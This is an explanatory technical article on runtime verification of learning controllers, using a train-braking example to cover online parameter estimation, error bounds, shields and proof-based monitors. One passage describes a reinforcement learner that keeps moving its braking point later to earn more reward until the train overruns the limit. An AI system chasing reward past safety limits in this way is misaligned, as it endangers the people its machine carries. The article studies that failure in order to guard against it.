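# Runtime verification of adaptive learning controllers using online model identification

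## Why a controller that keeps learning needs checks during operation

Runtime verification of an adaptive learning controller means checking a machine against a formal specification while the machine runs and its controller is still learning. A controller turns measurements into commands, such as how hard a train should brake. Most controllers follow a rule that their designers fixed before the machine went into service. An adaptive learning controller keeps changing its rule during service through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so what engineers proved about it beforehand may not apply to the current rule. The machine may also have changed, so the checks use a model of how it currently responds to commands. Estimating this model from measurements taken during operation is called online model identification.

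### A train that has to stop in time

The plant is the physical system under control, together with the surroundings that affect it. For a train, it consists of the vehicle, its brakes, the rails and the weather. The plant's state is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next, here the position x and the speed v. The controller picks an action at regular intervals called control cycles. In this example, the action is a commanded acceleration u. The controller's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be a formula, a table or a neural network, and it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one.

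In reinforcement learning, each step earns a reward, a number that scores the result. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest rewarding a train controller for speed, energy efficiency and passenger comfort. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The most common form needs no description of the plant. It acts, observes the new state and the reward, and corrects its estimate of how good the action was. On a physical machine, this process can lead the learner to try an action whose consequences nobody has worked out.

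Feng and colleagues model a train that does not respond exactly as commanded. Take such a train with round numbers. It runs at v = 20 m/s and must stop before a limit somewhere ahead. The controller may command any acceleration between −1 and 0.5 m/s², and chooses afresh every second. The actual acceleration is

a = gain × u + bias.

Worn brakes that deliver only part of the commanded effort could cause a gain below 1, and a slight downhill slope could cause a positive bias. The controller is not given either value. The true gain is 0.8 and the true bias is 0, so full braking slows the train at 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at a constant deceleration b is v²/(2b), which here is 20²/(2 × 0.8) = 250 m. If the engineers know only that the gain is between 0.5 and 1.2 and that the bias is at most 0.1 m/s², they can count on only 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 m/s² of braking and must keep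 500 m of track free.

The requirement that the train never passes the limit is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen and that a finite stretch of operation is enough to show a violation. If x is the train's position and e is the position of the limit, the property is x ≤ e at all times. Checking only whether x ≤ e now is a poor guide to action, because a train one metre short of the limit at 20 m/s passes the check but cannot stop in time.

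Engineers therefore look for an invariant, a condition on the state that implies safety and that every permitted action keeps true. For the train, the invariant can be x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, where b is a braking rate that the train is sure to achieve. This means that the train's position plus its stopping distance does not exceed the limit. Full braking keeps this condition true, because each metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by at least a metre. The controller may choose another action only if the condition will still hold at the end of the cycle.

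### What a proof made before deployment covers

Offline model checking determines whether every possible run of a model satisfies a specification. The engineer supplies a model of the plant that includes the policy and writes the specification in a formal language, and a program searches all reachable states for a run that violates it. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) note in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that the method mainly suits systems with finitely many states, and even then the number of states is often huge. For continuous quantities such as position and speed, a theorem prover can do a similar job. For example, the train proof of Feng and colleagues shows that, from any permitted starting condition, the train stays short of the limit however many times the controller acts and the plant responds.

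Either kind of result is stronger than any amount of test driving because it covers runs that nobody has seen. But when engineers verify a particular policy, the result holds only for that policy on the model used, and it can stop applying in three ways.

A controller that keeps learning may change its policy after engineers have verified it. Suppose the verified policy begins full braking 300 m before the limit, 50 m earlier than the train needs. The reward is higher for shorter journeys, so the learner moves the braking point to 280 m and then to 260 m, earning more reward with each update. At 240 m, the train crosses the limit at 4 m/s. Nothing in the learning process distinguished this update from the safe ones before it, and a penalty for crossing may correct the policy only after the train has crossed.

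Safety and robustness properties that held at design time can become invalid once an algorithm learns in operation, which Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) give as a reason for runtime checks in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Under the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, each new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance before use. For a learning system, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to be part of the operation or of the learning itself. The agency considers how to do this an open research topic.

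Another option is to freeze the policy while a check is running, as *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does. Its monitor tests whether a learned barrier, a function of the state meant to certify that the system stays in a safe set, behaves as it should on the observed trajectory. The policy stays fixed during each deployment episode, and any refinement happens afterwards. This suits a robot that works in short episodes, but a controller that learns at every cycle does not pause its learning for a check.

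The plant may change even if the policy does not. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007) puts the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail at 0.20 or more in the dry and as low as 0.10 in the wet, and in severe cases it can drop below 0.03. An emergency braking rate of 1.2 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.12. At 0.03, a train can brake at about 0.3 m/s², so the train in the example would need 667 m to stop. A policy that brakes at 260 m would take it past the limit at more than 15 m/s. Even the cautious 500 m would not be enough, because 0.3 m/s² is below the 0.4 m/s² that the engineers' bounds were supposed to guarantee.

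At Salisbury in 2021, a passenger train slid through a red signal and hit another train, although its protection system had triggered emergency braking. BreakingNews.ie's *Salisbury crash train ran 220 metres past stop signal* reported investigators' early finding that the wheels had slipped on the rails. The human driver had started braking too late for the grip available that evening.

The model may also have been wrong from the start. Suppose the engineers left out the gradient of the track. A 1% descent adds about 0.1 m/s² of forward acceleration, which increases the real stopping distance from 250 m to 286 m. A policy that passed verification with a braking point of 260 m would then overshoot, even though the brakes, rails and policy have not changed since the proof. Some error of this sort is always present. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*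 (2016) starts from the premise that any model deviates at least somewhat from the real robot, and that the proofs transfer only if the model is adequate.

Model checking can also err harmlessly, by rejecting a safe controller. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out that this can happen when parts of the model are deliberately loose, because the model may then include runs that could never happen in reality.

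Engineers have partial remedies that need no data from the running system. They can prove that an envelope of permitted actions is safe, rather than a single policy, so the proof holds however much the controller learns, as long as it stays inside the envelope. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such envelopes when the learning component can't be fully verified. Engineers can also assume the worst about the plant, but this makes operation inefficient. The train that keeps 500 m free begins its approach at twice the distance it normally needs on every trip, and it still overshoots on a badly contaminated rail. Measurements from the running train could help with both problems by showing whether the brakes are better or worse than assumed.

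### Judging, predicting and blocking

Leucker and Schallhart define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A monitor does the checking. It reads a trace, the finite record of what the system has done so far, and returns a verdict, either as the system runs or later from a recording. Checking one run usually takes much less computation than considering all runs, as a model checker must. Because the trace comes from the real plant, a monitor that uses only measured quantities does not need a model.

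The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. In the train example, a monitor for "never pass the limit" can return false at the moment the train passes the limit, but it can return true only if something rules out every later violation. When a monitor judges only the past, it therefore reports the violation of a safety property only once the violation has happened. Runtime verification in this strict sense detects violations but does not intervene.

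A monitor can warn of a violation earlier if it predicts the system's behavior. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) estimate the probability that the current trajectory will violate its specification. A trained predictor forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns the predictor's errors on earlier runs into a margin with a stated error probability. The experiments involve an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

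This works only if the earlier runs resemble the present one, and a policy that keeps changing makes that less likely. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) distinguishes the distribution behind the training data from the one in operation, and seeks a lower bound on the margin of satisfaction that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen failure probability δ. The logic introduced in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) allows one specification to state requirements on the observed past separately from requirements on the predicted continuations.

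Blocking goes a step further and prevents the unsafe action. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, class it as a separate technique, runtime enforcement. In reinforcement learning it usually takes the form of a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace the chosen action if and only if it is unsafe. From here on, "shield" means the second arrangement.

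A shield treats the policy as a black box, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) emphasises. Blocking therefore suits a policy that keeps changing, because the shield tests each action regardless of which version of the policy produced it. Timing also matters, because a decision cannot be discarded once the brakes have acted or failed to act. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) counts a bad control decision as recoverable if the software can discard it before the actuators receive it.

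However, the shield needs a model of the plant to decide which actions to block, because whether an action is unsafe depends on what it will lead to. Simple monitoring could do without this model, so blocking adds the risk that the model is wrong.

### One cycle of the loop

Online identification is meant to keep that model accurate. At the start of each one-second cycle, the train measures its position and speed and, when the sensors provide it, the acceleration that the last command actually produced. The software then uses pairs of commands and responses to update its estimates of gain and bias.

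An estimate alone is of little use to a shield. If the best guess for the gain is 0.8 but 0.6 would fit the data nearly as well, a stopping distance based on 0.8 may be too short. So the software also updates an error bound, a limit on how far the true values can lie from the estimates. The bound may hold with certainty or with a stated probability. Feng and colleagues fix a tolerated probability of failure for the whole operation, typically around one in a million, and each statistical tightening of the bounds uses up part of it.

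Next the learner proposes an action, and a controller monitor tests it before it is applied. Suppose the train is 510 m short of the limit at 20 m/s, the bounds are still the initial ones, and the learner proposes to coast. After one second the train would be about 490 m from the limit, but it needs 500 m to stop at the guaranteed braking rate of 0.4 m/s², so the test fails. The shield discards the proposal and hands over to the fallback controller, which is simpler and has its own safety argument. In this case it commands full braking. Its safety argument is the invariant, which still held at 510 m, so full braking from there is enough to stop the train before the limit, provided that the bounds are true.

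The intervention was unnecessary because, with a true gain of 0.8, the train could have coasted for another 250 m. Tighter bounds would have allowed the action, and as data accumulate, the distance the shield requires can shrink from 500 m towards 250 m.

At the end of the cycle, a model monitor compares the outcome with the prediction. After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the bounds allow a speed of at most 19.6 m/s. If the speedometer reads 19.7 and measurement noise cannot explain the difference, the plant does not fit the model. This comparison matters because a learned bound can become false. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the software replaces a bound on a fixed unknown, such as the gain, only when the new value is tighter, which is sound as long as the gain is fixed. If the brakes weaken halfway through the journey, the old bound stays in force even though it is now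 false, and the controller monitor keeps using it to approve actions.

The model monitor can detect the change only after it has happened. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* responds to a deviation with a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot, which is reasonable for a machine that can stop quickly, but a train at 20 m/s cannot. If the grip has dropped to the 0.3 m/s² of a contaminated rail when the train is 510 m from the limit, the alarm sounds one second later, when the brakes are already fully on, and the train still crosses the limit at nearly 10 m/s.

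## Estimating the plant model and its error during operation

Recursive least squares is the standard tool for estimating the train's gain and bias. It corrects the estimates after every cycle without storing old data. Bounding the error in these estimates is harder, because the shield uses the bound every second and the controller's actions determine which data the software gets.

### Recursive least squares, step by step

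Least squares chooses the parameter values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted responses. For the train, the unknown parameters form a vector θ = (gain, bias), and the known quantities that multiply them form the regressor φ = (u, 1). The measured acceleration is y = φᵀθ + noise, where φᵀθ = gain × u + bias. The plant may be nonlinear in speed or position as long as it is linear in the unknown parameters, so air resistance could enter as an unknown coefficient times v².

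Besides the current estimate θ̂, the software keeps a matrix P that records how uncertain the estimate is. Each new measurement triggers four steps, given here as in MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation*:

1. Prediction error: e = y − φᵀθ̂
2. Gain: K = Pφ / (λ + φᵀPφ)
3. Parameter update: θ̂ ← θ̂ + K e
4. Covariance update: P ← (P − K φᵀP) / λ

In step 2, K sets how far each parameter moves in response to a prediction error, and is unrelated to the brake gain. The forgetting factor λ is a number between 0 and 1, and for now it is 1. With λ = 1 and noise of variance σ², the matrix σ²P is the covariance of the estimates, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are their standard errors.

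Suppose the software starts with a gain of 0.85, the middle of the engineers' range, with a standard error of 0.2, and a bias of 0 with a standard error of 0.05. The accelerometer noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², so P starts with 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal. The first command is full braking, u = −1, and the accelerometer reads −0.75 m/s². The predicted value was −0.85, so e = 0.10. Step 2 gives K = (−0.76, 0.05), which applies most of the correction to the brake gain because it is less certain than the bias. The gain estimate moves to 0.774 and the bias estimate to 0.005, and the standard error of the gain falls from 0.20 to 0.098.

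P also acquires an off-diagonal entry of 0.19, so the errors in the two estimates are now correlated. At full braking the acceleration is bias minus gain, so one such measurement makes the difference much less uncertain but cannot show whether both values are too high.

### Forgetting old data

With λ = 1, the estimator weights all measurements equally, however old they are. This is right for a plant that never changes, but if the plant does change, *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022) points out that the estimator eventually stops adapting. For example, after an hour of one-second cycles, a new reading moves a simple average by only 1/3,600 of the prediction error.

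With a forgetting factor λ below 1, a measurement that is τ cycles old has λ^τ times the weight of the newest one. The estimator's memory is about 1/(1 − λ) measurements. At λ = 0.98 this is 50, and a measurement 50 cycles old still has 36% of the weight of the newest. MathWorks gives typical values of 0.98 to 0.995 for λ, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives 0.95 to 0.99. In *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) give 0.99 to 0.9999 and add that engineers usually find the value by trial and error because performance can be extremely sensitive to it. For a train with one-second cycles, these values give memories of 20 seconds to nearly three hours.

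An estimator with a shorter memory follows changes faster but averages out less noise. Suppose the bias is known and the train brakes fully, so that every reading measures the gain directly. With λ = 0.98, the standard error of the gain settles at 0.010, and with λ = 0.995 it settles at 0.005. If the rail then becomes slippery and the effective gain drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the first estimator takes 114 cycles to cover 90% of the drop and the second takes 459. A normal stop from 20 m/s takes 25 seconds, and after 25 cycles even the faster estimator's value for the gain is still 0.60, twice the true value.

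*Real-time system identification of superconducting cavities with a recursive least-squares algorithm* (2023) found much the same relation in resonators for particle accelerators. Its estimator could reproduce a parameter's oscillations when their period was a few times longer than the memory, and shortening the memory made the estimates noisier.

One forgetting factor may not suit all the parameters, because a train's brakes wear over months while the gradient under it changes within seconds. In *Recursive Least Squares With Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng (2004) gave each parameter its own forgetting factor to estimate the mass of heavy-duty road vehicles, which stays constant for long stretches, and the slope of the road, which varies. They tested the scheme in simulation and on real vehicle data. Another option is to vary λ from step to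 step, which *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) treats as a special case of a more general method. A third is to fit only the last N measurements, which MathWorks considers easier to tune when parameters change quickly and by large amounts.

### Why the commands have to vary

New data help only if they contain information about the unknown parameters. Excitation is enough variation in the control inputs for the data to determine those parameters. In principle, two readings at different commands are enough to estimate the train's gain, which is the difference in acceleration divided by the difference in command. With noise of 0.1 m/s² in each reading, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s². If the commands are −1 and 0.5, the furthest apart the controller may choose, the standard error of the gain is 0.14/1.5 = 0.094. If they are only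 0.1 apart, it is 1.4, twice the width of the range the engineers started with. Averaging over n pairs divides the error by √n, so the closely spaced commands need about 225 times as many pairs to reach the same standard error.

Repeated measurements at a single command cannot separate the gain from the bias. Suppose the train always brakes at u = −0.5 and measures −0.4 m/s². A gain of 0.8 with no bias, a gain of 0.9 with a bias of 0.05, and a gain of 0.6 with a bias of −0.1 all fit this measurement exactly. At full braking, the three candidates predict decelerations of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 m/s², which give stopping distances of 250, 235 and 286 m.

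The formal condition is persistent excitation. In the definition that Goel and colleagues use, there must be a window length N and positive constants α and β such that, for every starting time j,

αI ≤ φ_jφ_jᵀ + … + φ_{j+N}φ_{j+N}ᵀ ≤ βI,

where I is the identity matrix. The lower limit requires every window of data, however late in the run, to contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters. The richness of the input must match the number of unknowns: a single sine wave can identify two parameters, and white noise can identify any number.

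Prediction errors can be small even when the condition does not hold. Goel and colleagues prove that, for noise-free data, the prediction error of recursive least squares converges to zero with or without persistent excitation. At u = −0.5, all three candidate models of the train predict every reading correctly, and their differences appear only when the controller first commands a different value, which may be during an emergency stop.

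Forgetting makes a lack of excitation worse. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the input is a sum of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and is constant afterwards. With λ = 0.9, the stored information about one combination of parameters then decays to zero, because the estimator keeps discarding old data and nothing replaces them. When the data contain no information at all, P grows by a factor of 1/λ per cycle, so that at λ = 0.98 it is about 180,000 times larger after ten minutes. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this growth by its usual name, covariance windup. K grows with P, so the next noisy reading can throw the estimates far off. A large P does fairly reflect how little is known about the parameters, and a shield that derives its bound from P would become more cautious.

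Several methods limit the damage. Goel and colleagues restrict forgetting to the directions in which new information arrives. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) updates the estimates for a small drone only on samples with excitation. *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (2025) uses two forgetting factors and accumulated regressors, so that one informative period is enough and persistent excitation is not needed. All three retain old information about directions that the recent data do not cover, which is sensible if the plant has not changed in those directions. But if the brakes weaken while the train is cruising, the estimate of the gain stays out of date until the train next brakes.

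### How control hides the plant

A controller that performs well tends to produce poor data for estimating the plant model. A train holding a steady speed on level track needs an almost constant command, so the data contain less information about its brakes as its speed control improves. The textbook *Adaptive Control* warns that once regulation reaches a steady state, the regressors can average to zero, and under constant forgetting the estimator's gain tends to infinity. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because the learner tries many actions early in training but settles on a few as its policy improves, and the shield removes others.

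A controller can also do its job without learning the right parameters. In *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) combine a policy trained in simulation with an inner loop that adapts in real time, and test them on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform. They prove that the state stays bounded without any excitation condition, but that the parameter estimates converge to their true values only under persistent excitation. A shield therefore can't treat smooth operation as evidence that the model is accurate.

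The remedy is to vary the commands deliberately. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) builds this variation into a controller that plans its inputs ahead. If the estimator discounts old data, the estimation error then shrinks exponentially to a ball whose radius is proportional to the noise bound. However, passengers notice unnecessary braking, and close to the limit the shield may have to block the most informative commands.

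Feedback can also bias the estimates, so that they settle on a wrong value however much data the software collects. Least squares treats whatever the model does not explain as noise unrelated to the command. On gently rolling track, for example, the gradient disturbs a train's acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², equivalent to a slope of roughly 0.5%. The model's bias term is constant, so it cannot account for these changes in gradient. The controller holds the speed by commanding more power on climbs and less on descents. If it does this perfectly, the command varies while the acceleration stays at zero, and the least-squares estimate of the gain is 0.

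The error shrinks if the commands also vary independently of the gradient. When this independent variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the estimate converges to 0.58 instead of the true 0.8. When the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s², it converges to 0.79.

Underestimating the brakes only makes the shield too cautious, but the bias can have the opposite sign. A learner rewarded for saving energy might accelerate on descents, where gaining speed takes less energy. With the same numbers and the correlation reversed, the estimate converges to 1.02. The calculated stopping distance is then 195 m, 55 m less than the train needs.

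### Keeping every value that fits the data

An error bound has to say which parameter values the data leave open. Set-membership identification does this without probabilities. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit w̄ and keeps every parameter value that could have produced the measurements so far:

S_T = { θ : |y_t − φ_tᵀθ| ≤ w̄ for every measurement t up to T }.

*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) notes two properties of the set. It never grows, because a new measurement can only remove values. It also always contains the true parameters, because the mismatch between them and the data is the noise, which is assumed to stay within the limit.

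For the train, the shield needs to know the deceleration that full braking guarantees, which is gain minus bias. The engineers' initial ranges put it between 0.4 and 1.3 m/s². If the noise is at most 0.2 m/s², a first reading of −0.75 m/s² at full braking narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.95, and the distance the shield requires at 20 m/s drops from 500 m to 364 m. A second reading of −0.95 raises the lower end to 0.75 and cuts the distance to 267 m. A third reading of −0.80 equals the true value but rules out nothing. Readings with noise close to the limit narrow the range most, while a least-squares estimate benefits about equally from every reading.

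*System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (2025) proves that when the noise is bounded, independent from step to step and identically distributed, no method can shrink the estimation error faster than 1/T, where T is the number of measurements. Set-membership methods reach this rate, while ordinary least squares achieves only 1/√T. Halving the error therefore takes twice as much data with set-membership methods and four times as much with least squares.

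For the fast rate, *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) assumes bounded regressors and a form of excitation that adding random exploration to the commands can provide. The noise limit w̄ must also be tight. If the engineers set it at 0.2 but the noise never exceeds 0.15, the range for the braking rate can never become narrower than ±0.05 m/s², and the shield will keep requiring about 267 m.

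Setting the limit too low is worse. Suppose a sensor fault produces a reading of −1.10 m/s², a noise value of −0.3. The software then calculates that full braking achieves at least 0.90 m/s² and accepts a stopping distance of 222 m. This excludes the true value of 0.8 from the set permanently, because the set never grows. A later reading of −0.65 would leave the set empty, which proves that some assumption was false but not which one. By then, the shield may have approved several unsafe actions.

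A plant that changes also violates the definition, which requires one θ to explain the whole record. If engineers can bound how fast the parameters drift, they can widen the set at each step by the largest drift possible in that step. *An interval-valued recursive estimation framework for linearly parameterized systems* (2022) computes intervals for parameters whose change per step stays within known limits. In its example, the forgetting factor is 0.1, so the estimator relies almost entirely on the latest few measurements. If the train's braking rate can drift by 0.001 m/s² per second, the guaranteed rate falls by 0.1 m/s² over 100 seconds of cruising. A sudden brake failure would exceed any such drift limit.

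Many kinds of noise have no hard limit. For these, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on each noise value with a bound on the sample covariance matrix. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability after a finite number of samples, and the method also applies to a wide class of nonlinear plants. The method assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of some fixed width.

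### Confidence sets and repeated checks

A confidence set for least squares starts from the same kind of noise. Suppose the train's braking rate is estimated at a single moment fixed in advance, after 100 readings at full braking, or about four stops' worth. The average has a standard error of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 m/s². If the error is normally distributed, the probability that the estimate is off by more than 4.9 standard errors, or 0.049 m/s², is about one in a million.

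The shield, however, uses the bound at every cycle. If each check has an error probability of 10⁻⁶, the only general guarantee for a whole run comes from summing these probabilities. At one check per second, or 86,400 a day, the sum reaches 1 in under twelve days, after which it no longer guarantees anything.

The true probability of at least one failure is lower than the sum of the individual probabilities, because successive estimates share most of their data and their errors largely coincide. The difference is smaller for an estimator with forgetting, because it keeps replacing old data with new data that can introduce new errors. Even if the plant is constant, a margin of a fixed number of standard errors will eventually fail, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the average of independent readings will at some point fall outside it.

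A bound that holds at one fixed time also gives no guarantee at a time that depends on the data. The shield permits late braking when the estimated braking rate happens to be high, and a learner rewarded for short journeys will then brake late. The estimate is therefore most likely to be too optimistic when its accuracy matters most.

One repair is to allow a smaller error probability at each successive check. If the check at step t is allowed δ/t², counting from step 2, the total stays below δ over an infinite run. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin at the millionth check is then about 8.8 standard errors, compared with 4.9 if every check is allowed δ. The increase is this small because the normal distribution falls off so steeply. The shields of Feng and colleagues also divide a fixed total error probability, but they assign a share to each tightening of the bounds.

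Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, found a tighter solution that covers all times with one statement. Let

V_t = κI + the sum of φφᵀ over the data so far,

where κ > 0 is a weight that pulls the estimate towards a starting guess. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time t:

‖θ̂_t − θ‖_{V_t} ≤ R √( 2 log( det(V_t)^{1/2} det(κI)^{−1/2} / δ ) ) + √κ S.

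Here R measures the size of the noise, S is a known limit on the distance between the true parameters and the starting guess, and det is the determinant. The norm on the left is the square root of (θ̂_t − θ)ᵀV_t(θ̂_t − θ). It gives more weight to errors in directions that the data have covered, so the confidence set is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions with more excitation. The bound is called "self-normalized" because it measures the error using V_t, which is computed from the data.

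In the proof, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the noise and the regressors to construct a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game that never favours the gambler. It starts at 1, cannot become negative, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the run lasts and whatever rule decides when to stop. The confidence set can miss the true parameters only if the quantity has reached this level. The probability that the set is wrong at any time during the run is therefore at most δ, even if the learner chooses when to use it after seeing the data.

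The formula requires that the parameters are constant, that R and S are correct, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with zero mean, given the past and the current command. The noise condition allows the controller to use any rule to choose commands from past measurements, so the method suits a policy that keeps changing. But the train on rolling track violates this condition, because a gradient that lasts for many cycles makes the next disturbance predictable from the previous ones. The confidence set then shrinks around the wrong gain.

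*Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) derives a confidence set that is also valid at all times when the noise depends on its past values. The derivation treats measurements far enough apart as nearly independent and adds a term for the remaining dependence. If the required spacing is 10 steps, the part of the set's width that comes from the error probability grows by a factor of about √10.

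*Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2026) tightens the 2011 result by taking the root of the sum of squares of the noise term and the starting-guess term, instead of adding the two terms. This shrinks the bound by a factor of up to √2. The following figures apply the three bounds to the 100 braking readings, with δ = 10⁻⁶, R = 0.1, κ = 0.05, S = 0.45 and an assumed estimate of 0.80 m/s².

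| Bound | Holds | Margin on braking rate (m/s²) | Distance required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | at one moment fixed in advance | ±0.049 | 266 m |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | at all times | ±0.069 | 274 m |
| Simpson and colleagues | at all times | ±0.060 | 270 m |

For the train, a bound that remains valid under repeated checking requires an extra four to eight metres of track. In general, Simpson and colleagues show that when the data are informative enough, the error bound shrinks like √(log t / t) instead of 1/√t. They attribute the logarithm to the requirement that the bound hold at all times. They also ran 10,000 simulated identifications in which feedback determined the inputs. The share of runs in which the bound failed at any step was below δ.

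### What a single run can teach

Much of the older theory describes what happens as the amount of data tends to infinity, or assumes that the experimenter can restart the plant many times. But a train in service produces one continuous record, called a trajectory, and the shield needs bounds after 100 measurements. Recent work provides finite-sample bounds for a single trajectory.

*Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) considers a plant whose next state is a fixed matrix times the current state plus noise. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated matrix is at most a constant times √(d log(d/δ)/N), where d is the number of state components and N is the number of measurements. The result requires independent sub-Gaussian noise and a stable plant, in which disturbances die away on their own. It does not directly cover a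 control loop that includes a learner, because each policy update changes how one state leads to the next. The bound of Simpson and colleagues suits this case better because it treats the commands as known inputs, and only the plant has to stay fixed.

When random disturbances are unbounded, sampling faster does not improve the 1/√T error rate for a run of length T. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) proves that, for any estimator and any finite set of observation times within the run, there is a plant with such disturbances for which the error is at least c/√T with some fixed probability. Halving the error therefore requires a run four times as long. This result is consistent with the 1/T rate of set-membership methods, which assume bounded disturbances.

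Some controllers also use all-times confidence sets. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) uses them with recursive least squares to control an unknown linear plant while keeping the control cost low. Most of these results assume that the sensors measure the full state. When the sensors measure only some outputs, the estimator must also infer the internal dynamics. *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) begins this task by using least squares to relate past inputs to future outputs along one trajectory.

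Knowing the plant's physics can tighten an error bound more than a sharper inequality does. Simpson and colleagues compared two models of simulated heat flow through a chain of five temperature nodes. A general linear model had 35 unknown parameters, while a model based on the physics had only two. With the same data, the bound on the error in predicting the next temperatures was about a hundred times smaller for the physics-based model.

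The improvement depends on the physical model being right. A model class with two parameters excludes far more plants than one with 35, and the bound covers only errors in the parameters. If the train's brakes fade as they heat up, no constant gain and bias describe them, and the confidence set can still shrink to a single wrong pair of values.

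## Checking each action with a proof prepared in advance

The bounds on the train's gain and bias can change at every cycle, and the shield then has a fraction of a second to decide whether an action is safe under the new bounds. That is enough time to evaluate a formula, but too little to prove a theorem about the train. The required distances of 500, 364 and 267 m, for example, came from evaluating v²/(2b) with different values of b from successive braking readings. Engineers can likewise leave the bounds as symbols in a whole safety proof and complete it once, before deployment, for every value the bounds may take. During operation, the software only inserts the current numbers.

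### How to read the safety claim

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for stating and proving claims about software that controls a physical process. It describes both the software and the process as small programs. Feng and colleagues introduce it with a train that has only two options, accelerating at rate A or braking at rate B:

Ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)

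Plant = {x′ = v, v′ = a, for at most T seconds and while v ≥ 0}

The sign := sets a variable, and ∪ means the program may take either branch. A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails the test does not count. The test here guards the acceleration branch. The first three terms of the test give the train's position after it has accelerated for a full cycle of T seconds, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. In the plant, x′ and v′ are the rates at which position and speed change.

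The claim to prove is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)∗] Safe.

Init is the starting condition that A, B and T are positive and the train has room to stop, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. Safe is the safety property x ≤ e. The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So a train that starts with enough room never passes the limit, however many cycles run and whichever branch the controller takes in each.

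Ctrl does not fix when the train accelerates, so it defines a set of permitted actions. A learner can change its policy without invalidating the proof, as long as it chooses actions from that set.

The star allows any number of cycles, so the proof relies on an invariant, and Init can serve as one here. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks that one pass through Ctrl and Plant keeps the invariant true, and finds many of the proof steps automatically.

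### From a proof to a monitor

A dL proof applies to the real machine only if the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a way to check this during operation.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) sets out the two-part argument as it applies to self-driving cars. First, an offline proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe. Then the monitor takes an earlier and a later measured state and tests whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. If one does, the second state is safe because the proof covers it.

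The claim that some run of the model leads from one state to another can be written as a dL formula, with angle brackets instead of square ones. Before deployment, ModelPlex reduces this formula to arithmetic that contains no programs or differential equations. At runtime, the software inserts the measured values and evaluates the result as true or false.

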